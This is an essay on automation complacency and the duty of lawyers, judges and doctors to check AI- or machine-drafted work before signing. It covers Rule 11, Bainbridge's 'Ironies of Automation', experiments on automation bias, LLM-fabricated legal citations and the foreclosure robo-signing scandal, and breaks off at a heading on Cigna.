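# Signing AI-drafted work unread: automation complacency and the duty of lawyers, judges and other professionals to supervise

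## What a signature vouches for, and why people stop checking machines

Professionals often sign documents they did not write. A law firm partner signs a brief that a junior lawyer drafted, and a judge signs an order that a law clerk prepared. Other people rely on these documents because they take the signature to mean that someone competent has checked the contents. Since about 2023, the drafter has increasingly been a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Lawyers in several countries have filed documents citing court decisions that a model invented and nobody looked up.

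Even an honest lawyer can sign an AI draft without checking it properly. Suppose she has a brief due at midnight, two other clients waiting for answers, and a twelve-page draft that an AI tool wrote in a few minutes. The draft gets the facts right and reads well, and the tool's earlier drafts had caused her no problems. She reads the first pages closely, skims the rest and signs. A case cited on page nine doesn't exist. She knows how to look up a case and could have done it in a minute or two. Why didn't she, and what did she tell the court by signing?

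### What the signer promises

In US federal court, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets out what a lawyer promises by signing. The current text, quoted in *Rule 11 Signature Requirement* (Richmond, 2025), requires at least one attorney to sign every pleading, written motion and other paper. The court must strike an unsigned paper unless someone promptly corrects the omission. An attorney who presents a paper to the court certifies that it has a proper basis, to the best of the attorney's knowledge and belief, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". Under this certification by signature, whoever signs a document vouches for it, even without meaning to.

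The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Business Guides, Inc. v. Chromatic Communications Enterprises, Inc.* (1991) that signing a paper "denotes merit". A judge may give a signed statement extra weight because the signer risks a penalty if it proves baseless. That matters most when the judge has to act on one side's papers before hearing from the other. The Court had already ruled in *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989) that the signing lawyer can't leave the checking to a "trusted subordinate". By signing, the lawyer represents that "he personally has applied his own judgment". Someone else may draft the paper, but the signer has to be personally satisfied with it.

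Both decisions interpreted an older version of the rule, under which the signer also certified having read the paper. The current text drops that certification but still requires a reasonable inquiry. It is hard to see how anyone could make that inquiry without reading the paper, so the change doesn't help people who sign unread drafts. It does show that signers were always promising more than that they had read the paper. The lawyer promises that a reasonable check took place, but doesn't guarantee that every sentence is correct.

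A witness makes a narrower and stricter promise than a lawyer does, because the witness vouches for facts rather than for an inquiry. *28 U.S. Code § 1746* gives a signed and dated written declaration the same force as a sworn statement if the witness makes it under penalty of perjury, and it supplies the wording "the foregoing is true and correct". Prosecutors can charge a false declaration of this kind as perjury, as the Department of Justice notes in *Perjury Cases*. Courts rely heavily on the witness's promise because they decide many routine matters on written declarations without ever seeing the person who signed.

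Rule 11 does not apply to judges, because it covers papers that people present to a court. A judge's signature turns a text into an order that the parties must obey, officials enforce, and other lawyers may cite. By signing, the judge also vouches, mostly implicitly, for having personally decided the matter. Deciding a case is a non-delegable function, meaning that the office-holder must do it in person, whoever drafts the text. Law clerks and interns in chambers (the judge's own office) have long written first drafts without anyone thinking that they had taken over the deciding. But fewer people are in a position to catch an error in an order before it takes effect. An opposing lawyer and a judge may both catch a false citation in a brief, while correcting one in a signed order usually takes a motion or an appeal.

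### Bias, complacency and over-reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output and discount contrary information. It can lead a lawyer to act on wrong advice, for example by citing a fictitious case that the drafting tool supplied. It can also lead a lawyer to miss an error that the machine failed to flag, for example by filing a brief with a misquotation because a citation checker gave no warning.

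Automation complacency means monitoring a machine too little because it has usually been right. The term describes how someone monitors, so a person can be complacent for years without causing any harm. Over-reliance means accepting output that checking would have shown to be wrong. A lawyer who signs a hundred unread drafts that all happen to be sound has been complacent but has not yet over-relied. The habit of signing unread drafts is hard to break partly because nothing in the lawyer's own experience counts against it until a bad one arrives.

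In *Humans and Automation*, a survey of how people use automated equipment, Parasuraman and Riley call over-reliance "misuse" and say it leads to failures of monitoring and biased decisions. They call the opposite error, neglecting a machine that would have helped, "disuse". Refusing to use a good drafting tool has drawbacks too, so a sensible standard for checking has to leave the tool worth using.

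"Signing without checking" also covers three different failures. Some signers do not read the document. Others read it, perhaps carefully, but do not compare it with any outside source. They can catch a muddled argument or a wrong client name, but they can miss a fictitious case because nothing on the page shows that it is fictitious. Others try to verify the document but do it badly. They check only the first few citations, confirm that a case exists without opening it, or ask the program that wrote a citation whether it is real. Verification means comparing the draft with its sources, for example by opening each cited case and confirming that it says what the draft claims. An instruction to "review the draft" addresses the first failure but may do nothing about the other two.

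### Bainbridge's argument about monitoring

The best-known explanation of why people monitor machines badly comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), published some forty years before AI drafting. The paper is mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to a human operator, who usually has to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails. Bainbridge, a psychologist, argued that people are bad at monitoring and that years of it make them worse at taking over.

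Bainbridge started from research on vigilance, which found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can watch the display instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails, and operators do not monitor equipment effectively once it has run acceptably for a long time. A classic remedy was to make the operator keep a log, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. People can also tick a box marked "reviewed" without checking the work, and the same is probably true of many signature lines.

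An operator's manual skills deteriorate without use, and people recall knowledge less efficiently when they rarely use it. A formerly expert operator who has spent years monitoring may now be an inexperienced one, and has to take over when something has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. The monitor also lacks a current picture of the plant. Operators who ran a process by hand might arrive a quarter to half an hour before taking control to get a feel for what it was doing. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated systems of the early 1980s relied on the skills of people who had once run the plants manually, and that later generations of operators would not have those skills.

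Bainbridge thought a further difficulty was more serious. The owners install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job properly. If the computer weighs more factors and works faster, nobody can follow its decisions in real time. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and Bainbridge called this "an impossible task".

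Bainbridge's analysis of plant operators applies only in part to a lawyer reviewing a draft. The impossible task carries over least, because a document waits for its reader, and Bainbridge herself concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. Looking up a case takes no more skill than a junior lawyer has, and the answer is usually clear. Reading a brief is also not much like watching a dial that rarely moves. But two of her points fit very well: people stop checking a system that has worked acceptably for a long time, and they lose skills they don't use. A lawyer who has researched a field by hand may sense that a holding is suspiciously convenient, or know that the supposed court rarely hears such cases. Someone who has mostly approved finished drafts has less knowledge to base such suspicions on. For lawyers, this loss of skill is a plausible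 conjecture from the plant operators' case, and it would take years to show.

Some of her remedies also apply to AI drafting. She suggested giving operators a short period of hands-on control in every shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. Where a person must check a computer's decisions in detail, she wanted the computer to reach them by steps, and at a speed, that the person could follow, even if that made it less efficient. The nearest equivalent in drafting would be a tool that shows the passage behind each claim. She also remarked that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training the people who watch them. Few organisations consider this when they buy a labour-saving tool.

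### Where the attention goes

Bainbridge explains why monitoring is hard even for someone with nothing else to do, and most people who sign documents have plenty of other work. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the studies on both tendencies and explained them mainly in terms of attention. On their account, complacency arises under multiple-task load, when manual tasks compete with the automated task for the same limited attention. The automated task seems to be running well without supervision, so people attend to the manual ones.

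The lawyer at ten in the evening fits this closely. Her two waiting clients will get no answer unless she writes one, while the brief already looks finished. An hour on the clients produces something visible, while an hour checking citations will most likely confirm that they were fine. Shifting effort away from the brief is a reasonable response to what she has seen so far. It is a mistake only because a bad citation, though rare, would do far more harm than the loss of an hour.

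Parasuraman and Manzey also treat complacency and automation bias, which earlier writers had mostly kept apart, as overlapping results of the same process. Both tendencies appear in experts as well as beginners, which counts against the idea that experience cures them. If their account is right, telling reviewers to be careful should do little, because carelessness is not really the problem. Giving them time with no competing work should do more. Experiments can test whether such measures help in practice.

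### How a language model produces a false citation

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it computes how likely each possible next token is, given all the text so far, and adds one of the likely ones. Legal citations have a rigid form, with two party names, a volume number, an abbreviation for a series of law reports, a page number, a court and a year. The training text contains so many of them that a model easily reproduces the form.

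A language model is likely to cite a famous decision correctly because its training text repeats the citation many times. If a lawyer asks for authority on a point that few courts have considered, there may be no real case to cite. The model still generates a citation, with plausible parties and a plausible court, because a citation is what normally comes next in a brief. The prediction step does not check the result against a list of decided cases. Tools that search a legal database first can supply real cases, but the model still writes the sentence about what each case held.

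Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*, propose a more specific mechanism. They reduce a language model to a single "attention head", the component that weighs earlier tokens when the model selects the next one. They then sort the contents of a brief into four kinds and assign each a pair of numbers: (0.4, −0.3) for the facts of the case, (0.8, 0) for correct law, (−0.2, −0.2) for an unsettled legal question and (0.9, 0.5) for fabrication. At every step the model takes a weighted average of everything so far and outputs the kind that best matches it, as measured by the dot product. Given a prompt that mixes facts with an unsettled question, the model restates the facts twice, produces six pieces of correct law, and then invents a case.

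If the running average is (x, y), fabrication scores higher than correct law once 0.1x + 0.5y rises above zero. Each fact in the history contributes −0.11 to that sum (before weighting), each piece of the unsettled question −0.12, and each piece of correct law +0.08. So the correct passages eventually tip the model into fabrication. Restrepo and colleagues blame the unsettled question, but by their own numbers it delays the change. They also assigned the numbers themselves and describe the model as an intentional simplification, so nothing about a commercial system with billions of parameters can be inferred from the figure of six. This example is not enough to support their claim to have found a deterministic cause of fabrication.

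Their practical warning holds up better, and it does not depend on the physics. A run of accurate paragraphs persuades readers to relax, though it is weak evidence that the next citation is correct. A lawyer who checks only the opening pages and finds them sound therefore has little evidence about the rest of the draft.

Fluent prose makes this worse. Reviewers have long used the surface of a document to judge the work behind it. A junior lawyer who ran out of time tended to leave signs, such as a missing page number, a clumsy paragraph, or an unfinished sentence where the research stopped. Skimming for those signs and checking carefully where they appeared was crude, but it saved supervisors a lot of time. A language model writes the invented case in the same assured style as the real one, so reviewers still skim for signs that are no longer there. Bainbridge asked that automatic systems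 "should fail obviously", and warned that automatic control can camouflage a fault until it is beyond control, as a polished draft can hide a false citation.

Wholly invented cases are easy to expose because a search for the name finds nothing. Later errors are often subtler. Restrepo and colleagues mention a Colorado brief whose defective citations included misquotations and misattributed holdings as well as fabricated cases. When the case is real and only the quotation or holding is wrong, a reviewer who merely confirms that the case exists will miss the error. Catching it means reading the relevant part of the decision, which can take many minutes per citation instead of a few seconds and leaves less time for other clients.

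## Experiments on people who check a machine's work

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* centers on the link between complacency and having other work to do at the same time, which psychologists have been testing since the early 1990s. They and other researchers have studied how well people catch a machine's errors, first with students and pilots in simulated aircraft, and later with radiologists, physicians and people deciding criminal cases. In a typical experiment, researchers give people a machine that is usually right, make it wrong on a few chosen occasions, and count how often people notice.

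### Simulated flights

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people run a flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

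After about 20 minutes, people monitoring a routine with constant reliability were much worse at detecting its failures than people monitoring one whose reliability varied. Some of the constant routines had low reliability throughout, so constancy seems to have mattered as well as the level of reliability. When monitoring was the participants' only task, they detected failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. This is good evidence that competing tasks are a major reason people miss failures, although the half-hour sessions were too short to test Bainbridge's point that attention fades after about half an hour.

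Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment that she and two colleagues published in 1999. Eighty undergraduates flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button whenever they passed a point on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge went into the red. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended responses. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could be wrong but said that the map and gauges were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

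The students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events, while the students without it missed 0.18. The unaided group therefore caught 97% of these events and the aided group about 59%. Skitka's text gives 65% for the aided group, which doesn't match her averages. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Nine of the 39 students in this analysis followed all six, and only one followed none.

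On average, the students guessed that the aid announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so overrating the aid does not explain why they failed to look at the gauges. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the monitoring made more errors of both kinds.

Yet the aid improved the students' overall score, to 88.67 correct responses out of 100 from 83.68 without it. With the aid, they gave about eleven more correct responses on the 88 events where it worked and about six fewer on the twelve where it failed. Whether the aid is worth using depends on how much harm each error does. If an error on those twelve events had done twice as much harm as an error on the others, the aid would have done slightly more harm than good. A lawyer's AI tool might likewise fix many small faults in a year's briefs and still do more harm than good if it leads her to sign briefs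 that cite two or three invented cases.

### Radiologists given wrong readings

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested 27 radiologists, who had expertise that students at an unfamiliar console lack. Each radiologist read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system, and graded each image on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The suggestions were correct for the first ten images, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

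| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced readers got fewer than half of the images right when the suggestion was wrong. The table compares scores for right and wrong suggestions, so it doesn't show how the same people would have scored with no suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, also cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, because the system was simulated. Its suggestions were wrong for 30% of the later images, and a hospital would probably soon stop using a product with that error rate.

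A smaller experiment, reported in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did include unaided readings. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) in 20 brain scans, with and without AI markings. On ten of the scans, the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Only three readers took part at each level, so this is weak evidence that long experience gives full protection, and the mammography results suggest that it doesn't.

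*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a different weakness among radiology residents, who are doctors in specialist training. When the AI's risk estimates were wrong, the residents did not grade the images significantly worse, but they did make significantly worse decisions about what to do for the patient. In 19.4% of the cases they had graded correctly, they still changed the management plan to follow the AI's mistake. A professional can apparently read a document, understand it correctly and still approve something that does not follow from it. Asking reviewers whether they read the document would not reveal this kind of error.

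In all of these experiments, researchers made the AI err on purpose, and a good system in a real clinic is right far more often. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published the results of a Swedish trial in *The Lancet*. About 106,000 women had breast screening either with AI support or with the usual two radiologists. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% without it, and did not raise more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Interim results had already shown that AI support cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

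The Swedish trial is the strongest evidence that people working with AI can do better than people working without it, despite any automation bias. It doesn't contradict the mammography experiment, because a tool can mislead its users whenever it is wrong and still improve their results overall. The trial compared two ways of running a screening programme and did not measure how often radiologists caught the AI's mistakes, so a less trusting reader might have seen some of the cancers missed in the AI group. Screening programme staff also learn about many missed cancers when patients fall ill, so they can measure how well working with AI performs, whereas a law firm may never hear about a misquoted case that neither the opponent nor the court looked up.

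### Physicians advised by a language model

Researchers have tested physicians' use of language models more closely than any other profession's. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) reports that 66% of American physicians use language models.

An early trial found that physicians used GPT-4 too little. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with either their usual reference sources alone or those sources and GPT-4. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, not a statistically significant difference. GPT-4 working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians who had it must have passed over much correct advice, the error Parasuraman and Riley called disuse.

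Later trials had better results. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several, including one in which physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patient care but took longer. In a 2026 trial, physicians made better diagnoses whether the AI gave its opinion before or after theirs. Physicians working with the model did not clearly outperform the model alone in either trial. This weakens the common assumption that a human check always adds accuracy, at least for written cases that already contain the relevant facts.

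Those trials gave physicians whatever the model produced. To isolate the effect of bad advice, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compared physicians who received AI recommendations containing errors with a control group whose recommendations were error-free. All of them had training in the use of AI and could choose whether to consult it. According to AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% in the control group and 14 percentage points lower in the group given errors. For the physicians' first-choice diagnosis, the gap was 18.3 points. Both groups had AI advice, so the gap measures the harm done by the errors, which the physicians did not reliably catch despite their training. The newsletter mistakenly treats it as the harm done by using AI.

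A study of 46 physicians, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), is especially relevant to legal drafting because the model cited sources. The physicians answered 70.8% of medical questions correctly unaided, then 82.6% after seeing the model's answers and citations. They also rated whether each cited source supported the model's answer. When at least one source seemed to support it, they adopted 77% of the correct recommendations, compared with 34% when none did. But they resisted only 35% of the incorrect recommendations with apparent support, compared with 92% of those without it.

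The citations may not have caused the deference. The comparison depends on the physicians' own ratings, and someone who already finds an answer convincing may be more likely to see support for it in a source. Still, these physicians considered each source and asked whether it backed the claim, which is roughly what a careful lawyer does with a brief. When they decided that it did, they accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers.

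In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, suggestions from language models helped less experienced physicians, but not specialists, diagnose rare blood diseases. Biased suggestions removed much of the gain. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which correct AI support made an accurate decision ten times as likely, while incorrect support reduced accuracy to well below the unaided level. The review also reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify. If this holds for lawyers, they would be more likely to check whether a case exists than to read 40 pages to check what it held.

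One trial in working clinics found no sign that physicians simply copied a chatbot. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by physicians whose patients had used the chatbot with notes by physicians whose patients had not. A computer classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and they did not differ significantly on diagnosis, tests or treatment. The paper calls this compelling evidence against direct adoption of the chatbot's content. This is reassuring about wholesale copying, but a physician could accept one wrong detail without making the note look different to a classifier. The trial also did not plant errors for the physicians to find.

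### Deciding about defendants

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments modelled on the use of RisCanvi, software that estimates whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. An official sees the software's rating first, then presses a button to confirm or modify it, and does not have to form a separate opinion. The experiments tested whether people would do better if they judged the case before seeing the rating.

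In the first experiment, 150 people in an online sample from Spain read three criminal cases. In each case, seven witness statements pointed towards guilt or innocence, and participants rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI system gave the right assessment in the first two cases and the wrong one in the third. Half saw the AI's assessment before giving their own judgment, and the other half judged first. In the third case, 66.2% of those who judged first were right, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen the wrong assessment.

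The people who had judged first, mostly correctly, then saw the wrong assessment too and had to confirm or modify it. Only 43.2% of them ended with the right verdict, compared with 34.2% of the other group at that step. The difference was not statistically significant.

Few people in either group accepted the machine's wrong assessment. Of the 150, 25 did, 58 chose the right answer, and 67 chose "medium", which the testimony did not support. A manager who counted how often reviewers overruled the AI would have credited those 67 with independent judgment, although the wrong assessment had probably shifted many of their answers partway towards it.

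The second experiment used 260 Spanish speakers, nine cases with clearer evidence, and a scale from 0 to 100. The AI was wrong in three of the cases. When the evidence in those cases pointed to innocence, people who judged first put the probability of guilt at 18.1 on average, and people who had already seen the AI's assessment put it at 28.2. When the evidence pointed to guilt, the averages were 79.8 and 70.8. The advantage of judging first disappeared again once everyone had seen the wrong advice. Then 31.3% of those who judged first, and 29.5% of the others, got all three cases right.

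The participants were laypeople deciding invented cases with nothing at stake. A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested algorithmic advice in a real court for 30 months between 2017 and 2019, according to *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025). At a defendant's first hearing, a judge must decide whether to release the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or demand cash bail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports that the judge received the Public Safety Assessment, an algorithmic risk score with a recommendation, in a random subset of these hearings. The score estimates the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or commit a new crime.

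The early results in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) showed little overall effect of the score on the judge's decisions, though there were hints that it made them more lenient for women and stricter for men it rated as risky. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI advice to judges, reports the later analysis of 1,891 cases. When the court had the score, it followed the recommendation about 70% of the time, but wrongly lenient and wrongly harsh decisions were about as common as without the score. The algorithm's recommendations were less accurate than the unaided decisions and needlessly harsh, so a judge who always followed them would have done worse.

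Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the research so far does not suggest over-reliance by judges. They also cite a study of sentencing in Virginia in which the influence of algorithmic recommendations shrank over time. This is evidence against the idea that judges will rubber-stamp whatever a computer recommends, but it covers only a narrow kind of advice. A risk score is one extra item in a hearing, and the judge still has to look at the charges and reach a decision. A draft order already contains the facts, the reasons and the result, so a judge has to make an extra effort to form a separate view. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi left document drafting out of their review, so their conclusion doesn't settle whether judges over-rely on drafts.

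### What helped people catch errors

Having people make their own judgment before they see the machine's is the most promising change to the order of work, but the results are mixed. Agudo and colleagues found that it improved people's own judgments but did not protect their final decisions. They describe two earlier experiments with better results. In one, people who predicted whether defendants would miss court or be rearrested were most accurate when they made a prediction before seeing the algorithm's. In the other, people choosing healthier meals followed wrong AI advice less often if they had answered first, although some still followed it. Agudo and colleagues suggest letting the person decide, using the AI as a second opinion, and sending disagreements to someone else.

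A lawyer could apply this by writing down the main argument and the cases she expects to rely on before opening the AI's draft. That might expose a wrong conclusion, but it would help less with an invented case, because she would have no prior opinion on whether the case exists and would have to look it up.

Warnings did little in Skitka's second experiment, which used the same flight simulation with 144 students, 48 working alone and the rest in pairs. Showing half the participants the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid had no effect. In training, some students learned that they could check the aid's instructions, others learned that they must, and a third group learned about automation bias and the two kinds of error it causes. Out of six wrong instructions, these groups followed an average of 3.84, 3.31 and 2.59, respectively. Only the lesson on automation bias made a statistically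 reliable difference, and it did not help students notice events that the aid failed to announce.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report the same pattern in their published article on the experiment. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, however, states that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The two can be reconciled, since even the best-trained students followed more than two in every five wrong instructions. A short lesson on how automation misleads people seems worth giving, but a firm shouldn't rely on it.

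The pairs in Skitka's experiment missed as many events and followed as many wrong instructions as the students working alone. The co-pilot in each pair had to do multiplication problems at the same time, which makes the co-pilots a fair model of a busy supervising partner. A co-pilot with no other duties might have done better.

In a 1998 study, Mosier, Skitka and Heers had professional pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Pilots whom the researchers made accountable for their performance did not do significantly better than the others. But pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, double-checked more and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may make people check more, in which case firms could try to encourage that feeling, or conscientious pilots may be more likely both to check and to say they feel accountable. The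 study can't separate these explanations. The lack of a significant improvement among pilots who were made accountable suggests that courts may be wrong to rely on the threat of sanctions, although a simulation can't reproduce the fear of losing a licence.

The same pilots sometimes remembered seeing confirming information that was not there. A lawyer who tells a court that she checked every citation may therefore sincerely believe it and be wrong. A record of which cases she opened would be better evidence than her memory.

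Explanations are a popular remedy, but they have a poor record. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and pictures explaining the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. An explanation helps only if the reader can use it to find the mistake. A link to the passage behind a claim may do that, but it could easily make a lawyer who doesn't open it less resistant to bad advice, as supporting sources did with physicians.

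A firm could also plant a few false citations in drafts and tell reviewers to expect them, though it would need a dependable way to remove any they missed. The best evidence for planting errors is indirect. In 1993, Parasuraman and colleagues found that people watched a machine more closely when its reliability kept changing. But that machine switched between good and poor performance every ten minutes, which is a much stronger signal than an occasional planted mistake. The same experiments more directly support giving reviewers time to check drafts with nothing else to do.

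### From short tasks to long documents

None of these experiments gave lawyers a long AI draft and recorded whether they read it before signing. The participants were students, pilots, doctors, online volunteers and a court setting bail. A later section describes a field experiment with AI in Pakistani courts that is closer to judges' ordinary work.

Errors were also far more common in the experiments than most signers would expect. The aid failed on 12% of events in Skitka's first experiment, and the fictitious AI systems were wrong in about a third of cases in the mammography and defendant studies (excluding the first ten mammograms). Users would soon stop trusting a drafting tool that produced a false citation in every third brief, but one that did so in every two-hundredth might make them much less watchful than a short experiment could. Agudo and colleagues note that few of their participants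 accepted the wrong assessments, while officials who use RisCanvi agree with it 96.8% of the time. That gap may come from months of routine use. But a high rate of agreement doesn't prove over-reliance, because the software may be right about most of the prisoners it rates.

Other differences probably favour the signer. Gauges in the flight simulation returned to normal after ten seconds, while a lawyer can usually take an hour over a brief and look up anything doubtful. She also has a client, a reputation and possibly a licence at risk. And a sensible lawyer who finds one invented case will check all the others, so noticing one false citation can lead her to the rest. If a brief contains two, and she has an independent 59% chance of noticing each, the rate at which Skitka's students caught the silent events, she will notice at least one about 83% of the time. In the simulation, catching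 one silent event didn't reveal the next.

That calculation assumes she is reading closely enough to have a 59% chance, but the experiments don't measure that chance for a tired lawyer on page nine. To measure it, researchers would have to give practising lawyers long drafts with a few false citations and a realistic amount of other work, and log which cases they opened before signing.

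## Foreclosure affidavits and insurance denials approved in bulk

Most people in those experiments had time to check the machine but did not do so, whereas the people signing in two large American episodes had almost no time to check anything. Employees of mortgage companies signed sworn statements used to foreclose on people's homes. Doctors at the insurer Cigna signed refusals to pay for medical tests, spending about a second on each, according to internal company records. Neither episode involved a language model, so both help to separate the effect of the drafting tool from that of how an employer organises the signing.

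### What the foreclosure signers swore to

A mortgage servicer collects payments for a loan's owner and starts foreclosure when the borrower stops paying. The servicer has to go to court to foreclose in 23 US states and other jurisdictions, according to *Ally Financial, Incorporated Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012), a report by the Office of Inspector General of HUD, the federal housing department, which insures many mortgages. Courts there routinely decide these cases by summary judgment, a ruling on the papers without a trial. The papers often include an affidavit, in which a servicer employee swears before a notary that the servicer holds the mortgage and that the borrower is behind on it. Unless the borrower fights the case, nobody is likely to question that employee.

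Jeffrey Stephan signed such affidavits for GMAC Mortgage, which renamed itself Ally Financial in 2010. A Florida borrower's lawyer questioned him under oath in December 2009. In the transcript, *Deposition of Jeffrey Stephan* (2009), he estimated that his team of 13 brought him 10,000 documents a month, including affidavits, deeds and transfers of mortgages. He agreed that he trusted that his team had checked them and did not sign from personal knowledge. The team checked only which company he was signing for. It otherwise relied on the outside lawyers who had drafted the documents, but those lawyers were sending the affidavits to GMAC so that someone there could vouch for the debt.

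A lawyer for Nicolle Bradbury, a Maine homeowner, got more detail from Stephan in June 2010. In the *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010), he testified that he received about 400 documents a day. He compared the amounts owed with GMAC's computer records, and checked the borrower's name and his own authority to sign for the company involved. He didn't read the other paragraphs, including one stating that a true copy of the loan note was attached, and he didn't check whether the attachments were there. He had three days' training for the job and knew that judges relied on what he signed.

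The ABA Journal's *Ally Employee's Admission Could Pave Way to Nationwide Foreclosure Challenges* reported that the employee never read the paperwork, which is a little harsher than his testimony. He said he checked the figures on every summary judgment affidavit but conceded that he did not know whether anything else in the affidavits was true.

The HUD Office of Inspector General reported that Stephan signed 400 affidavits a day and up to 10,000 a month, but his estimates covered every kind of document he signed. By June 2010 he put the monthly total at 6,000 to 8,000, and said it might have been 10,000 the previous December. A month of 21 eight-hour days contains 10,080 minutes, so 10,000 documents would have left him about a minute for each, even if he took no breaks and spent no time running his team.

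Stephan also testified that a summary judgment affidavit took him five to ten minutes. At five minutes each, he could have signed at most 96 in an eight-hour day. His estimate could be right only if these affidavits made up less than a quarter of the 400 he signed each day and he spent no time on the rest.

Stephan's affidavits were wrongful because he swore that he knew the facts himself and had the records under his control. That was false even when the borrower owed the full amount claimed. A manager can properly rely on staff and lawyers to get a document right, but an honest affidavit would have said that GMAC's lawyers had supplied the text and that Stephan had glanced at the figures. A judge would have had little reason to rely on it.

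### From the depositions to the settlement

The Congressional Research Service's *"Robo-Signing" and Other Alleged Documentation Problems in Judicial and Nonjudicial Foreclosure Processes* reports that employees of JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo also testified in borrowers' cases in the summer of 2010. The practice became known as robo-signing. In September, Ally suspended evictions in the 23 states and jurisdictions where foreclosures go through the courts. Less than three weeks later, it announced that it had found no evidence of inappropriate foreclosures.

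HUD's inspector general then reviewed the five largest servicers of federally insured loans and found robo-signing at all of them. Ally, one of the five, refused to let investigators interview the people who signed. When the Justice Department tried to compel 18 employees to testify, their lawyers objected on Fifth Amendment grounds.

The HUD Office of Inspector General's *Bank of America Corporation Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012) describes the signing in the most detail. Employees signed stacks of documents 12 to 18 inches high without review, sometimes during unrelated meetings. One manager testified that a vice president had told her the information was already verified and that she only had to find the sticky note marking where to sign. Staff in India were supposed to verify the amounts owed, but no employee could explain to investigators how those staff did it. The quality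 control staff mostly checked that the name and title stamps were straight and legible. According to Swanson's *OIG Audit*, one Bank of America manager signed 67,908 documents in two years.

In February 2012 the Justice Department and 49 state attorneys general announced a $25 billion settlement with the five servicers. More than $20 billion of it was relief for borrowers, such as refinancing and reductions in what they owed, according to the HUD Office of Inspector General's *A Summary of the Foreclosure and Claims Process Reviews* (2012). The servicers also had to train the people who signed affidavits and make sure they had personal knowledge of the contents and had reviewed reliable evidence of the default. The settlement thus required servicers to change their practice to match what the affidavits claimed, rather than letting them weaken the claim.

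The sanction in Bradbury's own case was much smaller. According to Justia's *Federal Nat'l Mortgage Ass'n v. Bradbury* (2011), the trial court found that Fannie Mae, the mortgage company suing her, had submitted the affidavit in bad faith. The court dismissed the foreclosure without prejudice, which left Fannie Mae free to sue again, and ordered the company to pay what Bradbury had spent exposing the affidavit. It declined to hold GMAC in contempt, and Maine's highest court upheld that decision.

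### Cigna's PxDx system

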